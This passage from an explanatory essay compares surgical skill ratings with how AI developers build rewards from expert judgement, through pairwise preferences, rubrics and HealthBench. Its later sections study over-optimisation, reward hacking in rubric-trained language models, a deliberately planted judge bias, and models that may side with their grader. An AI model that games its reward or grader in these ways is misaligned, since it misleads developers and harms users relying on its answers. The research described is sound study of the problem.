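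Both predictions had an AUROC of 0.68. Besides the skill scores, both used the patient's age, weight, prostate size and a blood test result. Cui and colleagues do not report how well those four facts predicted recovery on their own, so it is unclear how much the skill scores contributed to either prediction.

The results for each part of the stitch are harder to explain. The model best reproduced the raters' judgement of how smoothly the needle went through the tissue (AUROC 0.86). Yet patients were less likely to recover bladder control if the model had scored their surgeon as smoother (ratio 0.54, confidence interval 0.33 to 0.87). Smooth stitching is unlikely to harm patients, so this probably reflects chance or other differences between the surgeons. The human scores for smoothness showed no clear link with recovery.

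## How AI developers turn expert judgement into rewards

Nearly all the automated raters in surgery learned from scores that surgeons had entered on a form. Developers who build rewards for AI systems have more options. They can ask an expert to pick the better of two outputs, give an output one overall score, or write criteria for a language model to check. The choice affects how much of the expert's tacit standard the system learns and what an auditor can later find out about it.

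### Choosing the better of two outputs

The easiest task for an expert is to compare two answers or two video clips and say which is better. She doesn't have to name a criterion or decide what separates a 3 from a 4. If she is a harsh marker, that doesn't affect the comparison, because she is equally harsh on both.

Developers usually convert these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which works much like the formula that ranks chess players from the results of their games. It gives each output a score *r* and assumes that the chance of one output beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

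P(A beats B) = e^(*r*_A) / [e^(*r*_A) + e^(*r*_B)] = 1 / [1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))]

If experts prefer answer A to answer B three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1, and the gap between the two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. If they also prefer B to C three times out of four, C scores another 1.1 below B. The model then predicts that experts would prefer A to C at odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time, although nobody has compared the two.

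A reward model learns to score outputs that no expert has seen. If it scores output A 0.2 above output B, it predicts a 55% chance that an expert will prefer A. Each time an expert picks A over B, training slightly widens the gap between the two scores.

Paul Christiano and colleagues made this approach prominent in modern AI with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People watched pairs of very short clips of simulated robots and video games, and chose the one closer to what they wanted. About 900 choices were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but awkward to define in code.

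Surgical researchers had tried something similar two years earlier. In *A study of crowdsourced segment-level surgical skill assessment using pairwise rankings*, Malpani, Vedula and colleagues (2015) cut recordings of 18 surgeons stitching and tying knots with a robot into single manoeuvres, typically 20 to 30 seconds long. Eight faculty surgeons and 147 lay people, mostly students, watched pairs of clips of the same manoeuvre and chose the more skilful performance. The lay raters finished within three days, while the surgeons took about four weeks.

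Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.55 among the surgeons and 0.41 among the lay raters. If raters picked the left and right clips about equally often, these values mean that two surgeons chose the same clip about 78% of the time and two lay raters about 70%. The two groups' majority choices matched on 83% of the 120 pairs that both judged. Malpani and colleagues leave open whether comparing clips works better than scoring them.

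They then trained a model to predict the choices from the robot's movement data. A new clip's score was the share of clips in a library that the model predicted it would beat, so a clip predicted to beat 30 out of 40 got 0.75. This method is simpler than Bradley-Terry, but the score depends on whose clips are in the library.

Finally, they combined the clip scores to predict the overall rating that one surgeon had given each session. The predictions had a correlation of 0.55 with her ratings. The typical error was 5.5 points on a scale from 6 to 30, only 15% smaller than the error from guessing the average every time. Her ratings may have been noisy, or the movement data may have left out what she was looking at, such as the tissue.

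Malpani and colleagues also dropped pairs on which confident raters disagreed too much, which left only 75 of the 120 pairs for comparing the model trained on surgeons' choices with the one trained on lay choices. Dropping contested pairs gives cleaner training data, but the models' accuracy figures (89% for surgeons' choices, 85% for lay choices) then apply to the clearer cases.

An auditor learns very little from a list of winning clips, because the list would look the same whether raters tended to choose the steadier camera or the better dissection. A 75% split could mean that every expert was slightly unsure or that a quarter of them hold a different standard, and the reward gap is 1.1 in both cases.

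Comparisons also don't show whether either output is good enough. In Deal and colleagues' gallbladder videos, even surgeons with top technique usually cut without the view they needed. An expert comparing two such videos would still have to pick one, and a reward model would learn to score it higher from data that didn't record that both were unsafe.

### One overall score

An expert who gives overall scores, such as marks from 1 to 10, can give two unsafe answers a 2 each. But the scores then depend again on how harsh or generous each marker is, and agreement on single scores is often poor, as Gates and colleagues found with surgeons. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites similarly low agreement in medical AI, where clinicians evaluating language models had an ICC of 0.43 with one another and a panel of language models reached 0.47.

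During training, a language model often does the scoring instead of the experts. Unless someone tells it what the experts look for, it will score by whatever standard it learned in its own training.

### Writing criteria for a model to check

AI researchers call a set of written criteria a rubric, a term they took from education. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research on rubrics and sorts them by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgement, an analytic one scores several qualities separately, and an atomic one reduces each criterion to yes or no. By these definitions, the OSATS global scale is analytic, despite its name, and the OSATS checklist is atomic.

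Most rubric rewards use atomic criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculate the reward for an answer as a weighted share of the criteria it meets:

reward = Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ

Here *c*ⱼ is 1 if a judge model decides that the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 if not, and *w*ⱼ is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfall criteria, which check that the answer avoids a known mistake, have a weight of 0.9.

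One of their examples concerns a 65 kg man whose blood has become dangerously acidic. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give him in the first four hours. In the reference answer, full correction would take 780 milliequivalents (40 × 65 × 0.3), but the recommended dose is only about 150 because correcting the acidity too quickly could harm him. The rubric built on that answer has seven criteria.

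Suppose answer A recommends 150 units and explains the danger of giving more, but includes no arithmetic. Answer B works through the calculation using all the patient's results, then recommends the full 780 units without a warning.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Recommends about 150 units over four hours | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Explains why to correct only partly at first | 0.7 | yes | no |
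| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Interprets the severity of the acidosis | 0.3 | no | yes |
| Does not overlook the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | yes | no |
| **Weight of criteria met** | 5.3 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| **Reward** | | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The dangerous answer, B, scores slightly higher. A complete answer would score 1.0 and beat both, but a system that has not yet produced one would learn to prefer B. The result also depends on how strictly the judge applies the "shows the calculation" criterion, whose full wording requires the answer to then note the lower dose. A judge that enforced this would deduct 0.7 from B's total, reducing its reward to 0.38.

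Answer A resembles the performance of the experienced family doctors in Hodges and colleagues' study, who skipped steps and got the worst checklist scores but the best global ratings. The weights are meant to keep a better answer from scoring lower, but here a correct formula and three less important strengths earn more points than the right dose and the reasons for it.

Gunjal and colleagues also want each criterion to be checkable on its own, without specialist knowledge. That makes sense for an automated judge, but it rules out criteria like "respect for tissue", which only an expert can apply. An expert can write "about 150 units" into a rubric because she has already made the difficult judgement for this patient.

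### How physicians wrote and checked HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, is the best-known collection of expert criteria. It tests models on 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own criteria written by physicians (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025). The 262 physicians came from 60 countries. According to TechRound, each criterion is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model checks the answers. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that HealthBench has 48,562 criteria in total, with a median of 11 per conversation. It also introduces a Chinese counterpart, which has 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each.

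To test the grading, physicians marked whether answers met a set of 34 consensus criteria. Agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between physicians and the model grader. The grader is therefore about as good as another physician, which isn't a very high standard because physicians often disagree with each other.

Borgohain and Mariathas reanalysed 60,896 of these judgements, covering 29,511 combinations of an answer and a criterion. Physicians agreed on 77.5% of the combinations, but they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two physicians marking at random at that rate would agree on about 65%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore only about 0.36, well below the 0.78 that Groenier and colleagues pooled from surgical studies.

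Differences in how leniently physicians mark explain little of their disagreement. They accounted for 2.4% of the variation in marks, and removing the votes of seven outlying physicians reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% includes differences between the answers themselves as well as disagreement about particular cases.

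Tighter wording would probably not help much either. Physicians disagreed more about criteria phrased as value judgements than about factual ones, but wording and length together explained only about 1% of the disagreement. Missing information mattered more, since the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous. Real medical uncertainty made no difference. This resembles the ureteroscopy study, where the video may have shown too little for surgeons to judge. But even missing context explained only about 3% of the disagreement, and most of it remains unexplained.

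Physicians also agreed more on clearly good or bad answers than on borderline ones, just as surgeons agreed more on easy cases. Some of this difference is arithmetic, because few raters can disagree about a criterion that nearly everyone marks as met.

The criteria that physicians agree on may also be the least useful for telling good models apart. OpenAI has published scores for several models on the whole benchmark and on the consensus subset, whose criteria at least two physicians validated:

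| Model | All criteria | Consensus criteria |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 88.7% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 67.2% | 95.7% |

GPT-4o and GPT-5 differ by 35 points on the full set of criteria but by only 7 on the consensus criteria, which have wider backing among physicians. The second gap may be smaller because those criteria cover more basic requirements. But most of the difference comes from the remaining criteria, so it matters whether other physicians would endorse them too.

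The 2026 successor, HealthBench Professional, partly answers this. It covers 525 tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot. The paper reports that three or more physicians wrote and repeatedly reviewed the criteria for each example. *InclusionMed* (2026) adjusts its reported scores for length, since longer answers can do better with automated graders.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in the company's product for clinicians, while physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. The physicians may have lost some marks by leaving out what seemed obvious to them, as experts do on checklists. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because in earlier work cited by Borgohain and Mariathas, physicians preferred a model's answers to clinicians' on most qualities. To tell whether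 the physicians lost marks for such omissions or because their answers were worse, other physicians could compare whole answers without seeing the criteria or knowing who wrote each answer.

### Adding up the criteria or weighing them together

The choice between checklists and global scales in surgical assessment has a close parallel in AI training. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small language model on about 20,000 medical questions, using criteria that another model had written from reference answers. The small model wrote 16 answers to each question, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

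In one version, the judge checked each criterion separately and a program added up the weights, as in the bicarbonate example. In another, the judge read all the criteria with their importance labels and gave the answer a single score from 1 to 10.

The single mark gave the strongest results overall. On HealthBench, it beat a judge working without criteria by up to 31% in relative terms. A parallel version for science questions gained up to 7% on a multiple-choice test. Gunjal and colleagues think fixed weights give a developer more control but can be brittle and hard to tune.

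This partly repeats the surgical result, since an overall judgement did better than a checklist total. But reading the criteria helped model judges a great deal, whereas completing a checklist first did not improve surgeons' global ratings in Regehr and colleagues' study, probably because the surgeons already knew the standard. Gunjal and colleagues also tested model judges on pairs of answers, one approved by practitioners and one altered to be worse. Criteria helped judges of every size pick the approved answer, and helped the smallest judges most.

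Generic criteria also worked differently in the two fields. The seven OSATS items apply to any operation, and experts use them well. When Gunjal and colleagues gave their judge the same list for every question, with items such as "response is concise", the trained model did worse than with criteria written for each question. While a surgeon can work out what "unnecessary moves" means for the tissue she is operating on, a small judge model apparently needs criteria that state what a correct answer to each question contains.

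The HealthBench gains call for some caution. HealthBench scores are also totals of criteria, and the same model, GPT-4o-mini, graded responses in both training and testing, so any bias in its grading could have raised both scores. Campbell and colleagues' emergency airway lesson had a similar problem because it taught what its checklist scored. The multiple-choice test avoids this problem because its answers are either right or wrong.

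Giving the judge labels for the importance of each criterion did not improve results in these experiments. A model trained with all the criteria and their labels scored 37.2% on HealthBench, and one trained with the same criteria but no labels scored 38.8%. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so the less important criteria were worth including.

### Criteria written by physicians and by models

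Physicians' time is the main cost of a benchmark like HealthBench, so developers want to know whether a model could write the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues compared several sources of reward by training on one part of HealthBench and testing on 1,000 other conversations:

| Source of the reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Overall mark, no criteria | 23.9% |
| Overall mark, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
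| Criteria from a model alone | 32.0% |
| Criteria from physicians | 34.8% |
| Criteria from a model with reference answers | 35.9% |

Physicians' criteria had an advantage here because physicians had also written the test criteria. Even so, criteria written by a model with good reference answers did about as well. Much of the expertise was probably in those answers, which the researchers treat as a substitute for expert supervision. But criteria that a model wrote without them still achieved about two-thirds of the improvement over having no criteria.

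*Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2026) uses no reference answers. The model being trained writes eight answers to a question. A frozen copy of the original model combines them into one better answer and uses it to write at least five yes-or-no criteria. GPT-4o then checks each of the eight answers against the criteria, and the reward is the share met. In the paper's example, an answer about mild high blood pressure meets four out of five criteria, including "recommends consulting a healthcare provider", and gets a reward of 0.8.

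They tried this on three small models from different families (Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B) and tested them with physicians' criteria for 500 other HealthBench conversations. On two of the models, training with self-written criteria worked about as well as training with physicians' criteria. On all three, it worked better than asking a judge directly whether an answer matched the combined one.

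The result shows that a model can already produce much of what physicians write down. General models are trained on a great deal of medical advice, and a criterion like "recommends consulting a healthcare provider" can be written without clinical experience. GPT-4o was also probably more capable than the models it was judging, which may explain some of the ability. A developer with a small model and a limited budget could reasonably start with self-written criteria and use physicians only to check them.

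This comparison doesn't show that a model has learned the physicians' tacit standard. Models from both kinds of training were tested against the same list of written criteria. If physicians can recognise something in a good answer that they didn't write down, it would be missing from both their criteria and the test, and the two methods would look equal whether or not the model could recognise it too. Regehr and colleagues could detect what their checklist missed only because surgeons also gave global ratings. The same design would work here, with physicians choosing between whole answers from the two trained models.

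The method may also depend on what the model already knows. A mistake that appears in all eight answers can easily pass into the combined answer and then into the criteria. Jayalath and colleagues found that improvement levels off as the eight answers become more alike, because they leave little disagreement to resolve.

Consistent scores would not prove expertise either. When Olsen and colleagues gave a rating form to lay volunteers, the form's items had high internal consistency (0.94), but a single volunteer's reliability was only 0.29 and the volunteers could not tell surgeons' skill levels apart.

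### A hundred grades from experts

Developers can also ask experts to grade a small sample and explain their grades, then build criteria from the explanations. Bansal, Amer and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard tried this in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (October 2026). They trained a small model to reword questions so that a search system would find documents that answer them.

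Experts graded about 100 rewordings from 0 to 2 and explained whether each one kept the meaning, kept the important names and dates, was specific enough, and was cleanly written. The researchers turned these four questions into criteria weighted 0.35, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15. A judge model scores each rewording 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion, so a rewording with full marks except for a 1 on names and dates gets 0.875 out of 1. The final reward combines this score with a measure of how well the search went.

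Unlike a pass-or-fail reward, grades can separate a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Training compares eight attempts at the same question, and if all eight fail, a pass-or-fail reward gives no basis for preferring any of them. When each attempt has a 10% chance of passing, all eight fail 43% of the time (0.9⁸). In a test on the untrained model, a pass-or-fail reward distinguished between attempts for 6.5% of questions, compared with about 44% for the blended reward.

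The table shows how often the search put a document containing the answer among its top three results:

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Original question, no rewording | 71.9% |
| Trained on pass or fail | 68.0% |
| Trained on graded search results | 71.9% |
| Trained on search results and expert criteria | 73.6–74.0% |

The paper's headline gain of up to 6 points is measured against the pass-or-fail version, which did worse than leaving the question alone. The best gain over leaving the question alone was 2.1 points. With 9,000 test questions, that gain is probably more than sampling error, though each figure comes from a single training run.

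The search results are the real goal here, but training on them alone achieved nothing at this depth. Training did achieve something when the experts' criteria were added. Ratings of surgical videos have a similar advantage over patient outcomes, because they can show what to change. Bansal and colleagues also used two judge models, neither of them involved in training, to mark the final answers. Both gave slightly higher marks when the reward had included the experts' criteria.

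However, the study is a weak test of specialist expertise, because its questions came from a general-knowledge collection and any careful reader could judge whether a rewording keeps the names and dates. The researchers checked the judge's scores against the experts' grades before training, but they give no figure for how well the experts agreed. If the 100 grades reflect one person's habits, the reward will repeat those habits throughout training.

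### Writing criteria for each pair

Criteria can also make comparisons easier to audit. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, have a judge model list the important differences between two answers and then write weighted criteria for that pair. The judge compares the answers on each criterion, from −2 if the first is much worse to +2 if it is much better. A program then takes the weighted average:

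*s* = Σ *w*ₖ*v*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ

Suppose the first answer is slightly more accurate (weight 5, verdict +1), much less complete (weight 3, verdict −2) and slightly better in tone (weight 2, verdict +1). Its score is (5 − 6 + 2) / 10, or 0.1. The answer barely wins, and an auditor can see that it won on accuracy despite leaving a lot out.

Sixteen answers make 120 pairs, too many to compare during training, so the system picks one answer at random and compares the other 15 with it. When testing the judge, the researchers ran each comparison in both orders and accepted a winner only if the two results matched, because model judges can be biased towards the answer that comes first.

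On four benchmarks of human preferences, this method averaged 89.4, compared with 86.1 when the judge scored answers one at a time under the same general guidance. Models trained with pairwise criteria averaged 71.3 on five tests, compared with 69.4 for one-at-a-time criteria and 68.4 for an ordinary reward model. Nearly three-quarters of the gain over the reward model came from one test, JudgeMark, and the score on another test fell by a point.

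The general guidance mattered a lot. A search program edited it repeatedly and kept the versions that agreed best with people's choices on about 2,000 pairs, which raised the judge's score on one benchmark from 85.4 to 90.7. This is a promising way to handle a tacit standard, because people only have to choose, and the program searches for wording that reproduces their choices. Surgeons could do the same with pairs of clips. They would still need to read the resulting guidance critically, since a phrase that rewards steady camera work might reproduce their choices without describing surgical skill.

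### Checks that are common in surgery

Surgical researchers usually report how well raters agree, though they often choose a poor statistic. Of the AI studies described here, only HealthBench reports detailed figures for agreement between experts. The training studies mostly report the trained model's benchmark score, which is weak evidence of how reliable the judgements behind the reward are.

HealthBench's agreement figures measure agreement on whether an answer meets a given criterion, but not whether a second physician would have written the same criterion. The surgeons Yeung and colleagues interviewed had fewer than half of their steps in common, even for basic skills. A developer could test whether such differences matter by having two physicians independently write criteria for the same conversations, training one model on each set, and checking whether other physicians can tell the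 models' answers apart.

Outcome validity is even rarer. Bansal and colleagues come closest, because finding the right document is an actual result rather than an opinion. HealthBench scores answers in test conversations, so it cannot measure whether people who follow higher-scoring advice become healthier.

Surgical researchers have struggled with this check because a single surgeon rarely has enough cases. AI developers have far more. By early 2026, more than 40 million people a day were using ChatGPT for health questions, according to Borgohain and Mariathas. Suppose 60% of users with worrying symptoms get appropriate care after advice from the current version of a model, and 65% would after advice from a version with a higher rubric score. By the formula used earlier to compare two surgeons' complication rates, detecting that difference would take about 1,500 such users per version.

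The developer could also assign users to versions at random, so that neither version gets the harder cases, whereas the best surgeons may get harder cases than their peers. Following up with users would require their consent and some access to their records. Comparing two versions, like comparing two surgeons, would show only whether those two differ. The developer would need to compare many versions to show that higher rubric scores generally go with better care.

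## What happens when the score becomes the target

Evidence that higher-scoring models give better care would apply only to the models a developer has already built. Claim 5 is that higher scores still go with better care in new models produced by further training on the score. The surgical studies of ratings and recovery provide little evidence about this, because the surgeons in them had little to gain from a high rating.

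### Choosing the best of a thousand

Suppose that surgeons' ratings and their patients' results correlate at 0.5, close to the Illinois figure for colon surgery, and that both follow a normal distribution. The highest-rated of 1,000 surgeons will then be about 3.2 standard deviations above average on the rating, but only about 1.6 above average on results. With both measured in standard deviations from the average, the rule is:

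expected goal = correlation × proxy

The rest of that surgeon's high rating comes from luck, raters' quirks and qualities that make no difference to patients. On these assumptions, a wider search still raises the goal, but only half as fast as it raises the proxy.

Now suppose that one performance in 500 has a feature that makes raters add 5 standard deviations to the score, although it has nothing to do with quality. The feature is so rare that the correlation only falls from 0.50 to 0.49. A study comparing ratings with outcomes would almost certainly miss it, but a search through 1,000 performances has an 86% chance of including at least one. The table shows the expected position of the top-scoring performance, in standard deviations above average:

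| Best of | Proxy, no flaw | Goal, no flaw | Goal, with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

When the score has the flaw, the highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs is worse for patients than the highest-scoring of 10. Training can do more damage than a single search because each round makes the feature more common. A feature that starts in 1 output in 500 can end up in most of them.

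Over-optimisation means pursuing a proxy so hard that its score keeps rising while the real goal stalls or gets worse. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), Gao and colleagues showed this in 2023 with learned reward models. Past a certain point, optimisation lowered the score from a separate "gold" reward model that stood in for the real goal.

### Coaching raises scores

Surgeons sometimes work to raise their ratings. In video-based coaching, an expert goes through a recording with the person who operated and suggests improvements. Anderson, Gillanders and colleagues (2025) reviewed 15 randomised trials with 382 residents and students in *Video Killed the Radio Star*. In the nine trials with usable final scores, coached participants finished 0.71 standard deviations above the others (confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04), so the average coached participant would outscore about 76% of the uncoached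 ones. The advantage was not statistically significant when the comparison group had received training videos or lecture slides instead.

*Video-based coaching for surgical residents* (Daniel, McKechnie and colleagues, 2023), an earlier review of 11 trials, found a borderline difference in final scores (0.53, interval 0.00 to 1.01) but a much larger difference in improvement (1.62). Random assignment should make those two figures more alike. The coached residents in some trials may have started with lower scores, and people who start low tend to improve partly by chance.

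The trials measured skill, mostly with OSATS scores, and 11 of the 15 that Anderson and colleagues reviewed used simulated tasks. The trials show that people can raise their scores with help, but they don't show that patients benefit.

Michigan's obesity surgeons tracked patients during a coaching programme that ran from 2015 to 2018. Coached surgeons' operations became about 14 minutes shorter. Their complication rates did not change significantly, but the results were too imprecise to rule out a worthwhile improvement. The five urologists who received crowd scores and feedback for a year had fewer complications of some kinds, but their scores did not change significantly.

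None of this suggests that coaching harms patients, but coaching is a mild test of over-optimisation because a coach knows why economy of movement is on the form and would not advise a trainee to hurry past an artery to save a few moves.

### Examinations on video

Surgeons have a stronger reason to pursue a score when it decides whether they pass. Japan has used such a score to certify keyhole surgeons since 2004. *Five year experience of the laparoscopic skill accreditation system in Japan* describes how applicants submit unedited recordings, which two judges mark without knowing who operated. The judges award up to 60 points on general criteria and up to 40 on criteria for the particular operation, and applicants need 70 to pass.

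A surgeon can easily raise her score without operating better by choosing which operation to submit. Suppose her operations average 3.0 on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.4. If she films 20 and submits the best, she can expect to score about 3.75, higher than a colleague who averages 3.5 and submits one at random.

The Japanese hernia examination partly guards against surgeons choosing their best videos. According to *Endoscopic Surgical Skill Qualification System in Japan*, candidates submit three unedited videos and the society picks at random which to examine. But the same surgeon could send her best three out of 20 and still expect a score of about 3.6. She would lose this advantage if the society picked at random from everything she had recorded.

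Applicants can also try again. Matsuda and Terachi (2011) report that 906 urologists applied over six years and 62.3% passed. The two referees agreed 65.7% of the time on whether a video should pass. If each referee passed about 62% of videos, they would agree 53% of the time by chance.

The pass rate was 62.2% for first attempts, 64.1% for second attempts and 55.6% for later ones. People who had already failed once passed about as often as new applicants. They may have improved, but with referees this inconsistent, some would pass just by sending another video. At those rates, someone prepared to try three times would have about a 94% chance of passing.

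The certificate still seems to tell us something about patient outcomes. In Japanese registry data from 2014 to 2016, leaks after keyhole stomach surgery were somewhat less common when a certified surgeon operated, but death rates did not clearly differ. Hernia recurrences also fell nationally during the 2010s, and *Endoscopic Surgical Skill Qualification System in Japan* attributes much of this fall to the examination. But there was no comparison group, so surgeons' growing experience with the operation could equally explain it.

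The United States has not gone as far. After the American Board of Surgery's pilot, 70% of surgeons surveyed thought video assessment in continuing certification could improve skills, and two-thirds thought it could help find and retrain underperforming surgeons. Pryor and colleagues recommended that the Board consider it further. The Board's *Board Update* (November 2025) describes knowledge tests and more than 525,000 workplace assessments of residents, but does not mention video. Video assessment is not a fundamental part of formal surgical training in Australia either, according to *An Australian perspective of using video for the assessment of laparoscopic surgery*.

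### When surgeons' death rates became public

Even patient outcomes become a proxy once somebody publishes them, because a surgeon can improve his results by turning away high-risk patients. Suppose 100 people need heart bypass surgery, of whom 80 have a 1% risk of dying from the operation and 20 have a 10% risk. A surgeon who operates on all of them can expect 2.8 deaths, a rate of 2.8%. If he turns away ten high-risk patients, he can expect 1.8 deaths among the other 90, and his published rate falls to 2.0%. But if those ten each have a 20% risk of dying without surgery, expected deaths among all 100 people rise from 2.8 to 3.8.

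Statisticians adjust published rates for patients' risk to prevent this, but they can adjust only for what the database records. A surgeon who has examined the patient may know of other risks.

In December 1990, New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after bypass surgery. It added individual surgeons' rates in 1992, the same year Pennsylvania published both. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared trends among elderly patients in those two states with trends elsewhere between 1987 and 1994, using patients' hospital use in the previous year to judge how ill they were.

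By that measure, bypass patients in the two states became about 4% to 5% less ill relative to those elsewhere. Heart attack patients, whom hospitals can do little to select because they arrive as emergencies, did not. More heart attack patients had a bypass, but the increase was only among the healthier ones. Among the sicker ones, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points from a base of 9.4%.

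Teaching hospitals began to treat more severe heart attack cases, so some sicker patients probably benefited from going to better hospitals. But Dranove and colleagues concluded that report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. They also cite a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier bypass candidates because of the report cards.

Earlier studies in New York had found large improvements in care. Dranove and colleagues object that those studies counted only patients who had surgery, so they could not detect harm to people whom surgeons turned away. Their own comparison also has a weakness, because something else may have changed in the two states during those years.

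A later finding weakens the case that report cards caused deaths. The Incidental Economist's *The unintended consequences of public reporting of mortality outcomes* cites Joynt and colleagues, who found no difference in overall heart attack deaths between states with and without public reporting. Surgeons may have been turning away patients who would not have benefited from an operation.

The best counter-evidence comes from England, which began publishing individual bowel surgeons' results in June 2013. *Effect of public reporting of surgeons’ outcomes on patient selection* (Vallance, Fearnhead and colleagues, 2018) followed 111,431 people with bowel cancer, including those who never had surgery.

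| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who had major surgery | 63.3% | 63.2% |
| Predicted deaths after planned surgery | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Operations classed as urgent, so left out of the figures | 15.5% | 15.6% |
| Actual deaths after planned surgery | 2.8% | 2.1% |

Surgeons do not seem to have avoided risky patients or reclassified operations to keep them out of the published figures. Deaths fell faster than the existing trend, while deaths after urgent operations, which the published figures left out, did not fall. Other changes in care around 2013 could explain part of the improvement.

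The English system left little room for manipulating the data, because deaths came from national records and audit staff rather than surgeons entered the clinical data. Surgeons could still have refused to operate, but apparently they did not do so more often. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) argues that report cards affect patient selection only when they are public. The English results suggest that publication alone is not enough to cause this effect.

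### Language models trained on rubrics

Researchers can observe over-optimisation more directly in language models, because they can save a model at many points in training and have better judges re-mark each version's answers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on medical and science questions with rubric rewards. A separate panel of three models, not used in training and more capable than the training judge, marked the same answers with the same criteria.

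After every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. They then calculated the share, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no rise | 19–28%, no rise |

With the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, most of the apparent progress late in training was false. The medical model's score on HealthBench peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. A common error was to give an answer credit for a criterion with several parts when it met only one of them. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes about a seventh as often.

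A better judge could not make up for what the criteria left out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the original medical model with answers from the version trained with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the criteria, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged the answers as a whole, without criteria. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

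This resembles how Regehr and colleagues used surgeons' global ratings to find what a checklist had missed. Here the overall judgements also came from models, and physicians might have preferred the longer answers. Each result comes from a single training run.

The criteria probably explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9% rewarded accuracy or the absence of faults. Listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can meet a criterion about advising users to see a doctor by adding a stock disclaimer, without reasoning about safety.

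A made-up example shows how such criteria can work well at first. Suppose each relevant fact adds one point to the rubric score. Real quality also rises at first, but then falls as the answer becomes tiring to read and the later facts are more often wrong. With *n* facts, let quality be *n* − *n*²/20:

| Facts | Rubric score | Real quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 8 | 4.8 |
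| 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 15 | 15 | 3.75 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 |

If ordinary answers contain two to eight facts, with each count equally common, score and quality correlate at 0.985. A developer who checked the rubric on those answers would find it almost perfect. Training would then push the model past ten facts, where each additional fact raises the score but makes the answer worse.

HealthBench would not reliably reveal this problem, because about three-quarters of its scoring weight rewards responses for including something. The model trained with the stronger judge kept improving on HealthBench until training ended.

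### Planting a bias to see whether a model finds it

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which biases a judge has. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) solved this by adding a bias themselves in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They gave a small model a bonus of 0.5 whenever its answer had a chosen superficial feature, such as a certain tone or self-praise, and separately tracked the score without the bonus.

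The experiments tested four features on two sets of tasks. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and its score without the bonus stalled or fell. On health questions, the untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and a model trained without any added bias scored 47.4. A model rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1, lower than the untrained model.

Exploitation began between step 68 and step 478. It tended to begin sooner when the rewarded feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones, although six runs are too few to be sure. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary learning makes such a feature more common before the model starts to exploit it. The steady camera from the earlier example would be such a feature if good surgeons also tended to have good camera assistants.

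The researchers chose the size of the bonus, so their results show how exploitation develops but not how often it happens with an ordinary judge.

### Models that side with the grader

The models in these experiments could have learned their habits without any notion of being graded. A more capable model may form beliefs about what its grader rewards and act on them. This is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards what the developer intends, a model that aims to satisfy the grader behaves the same way as one that aims to satisfy the developer.

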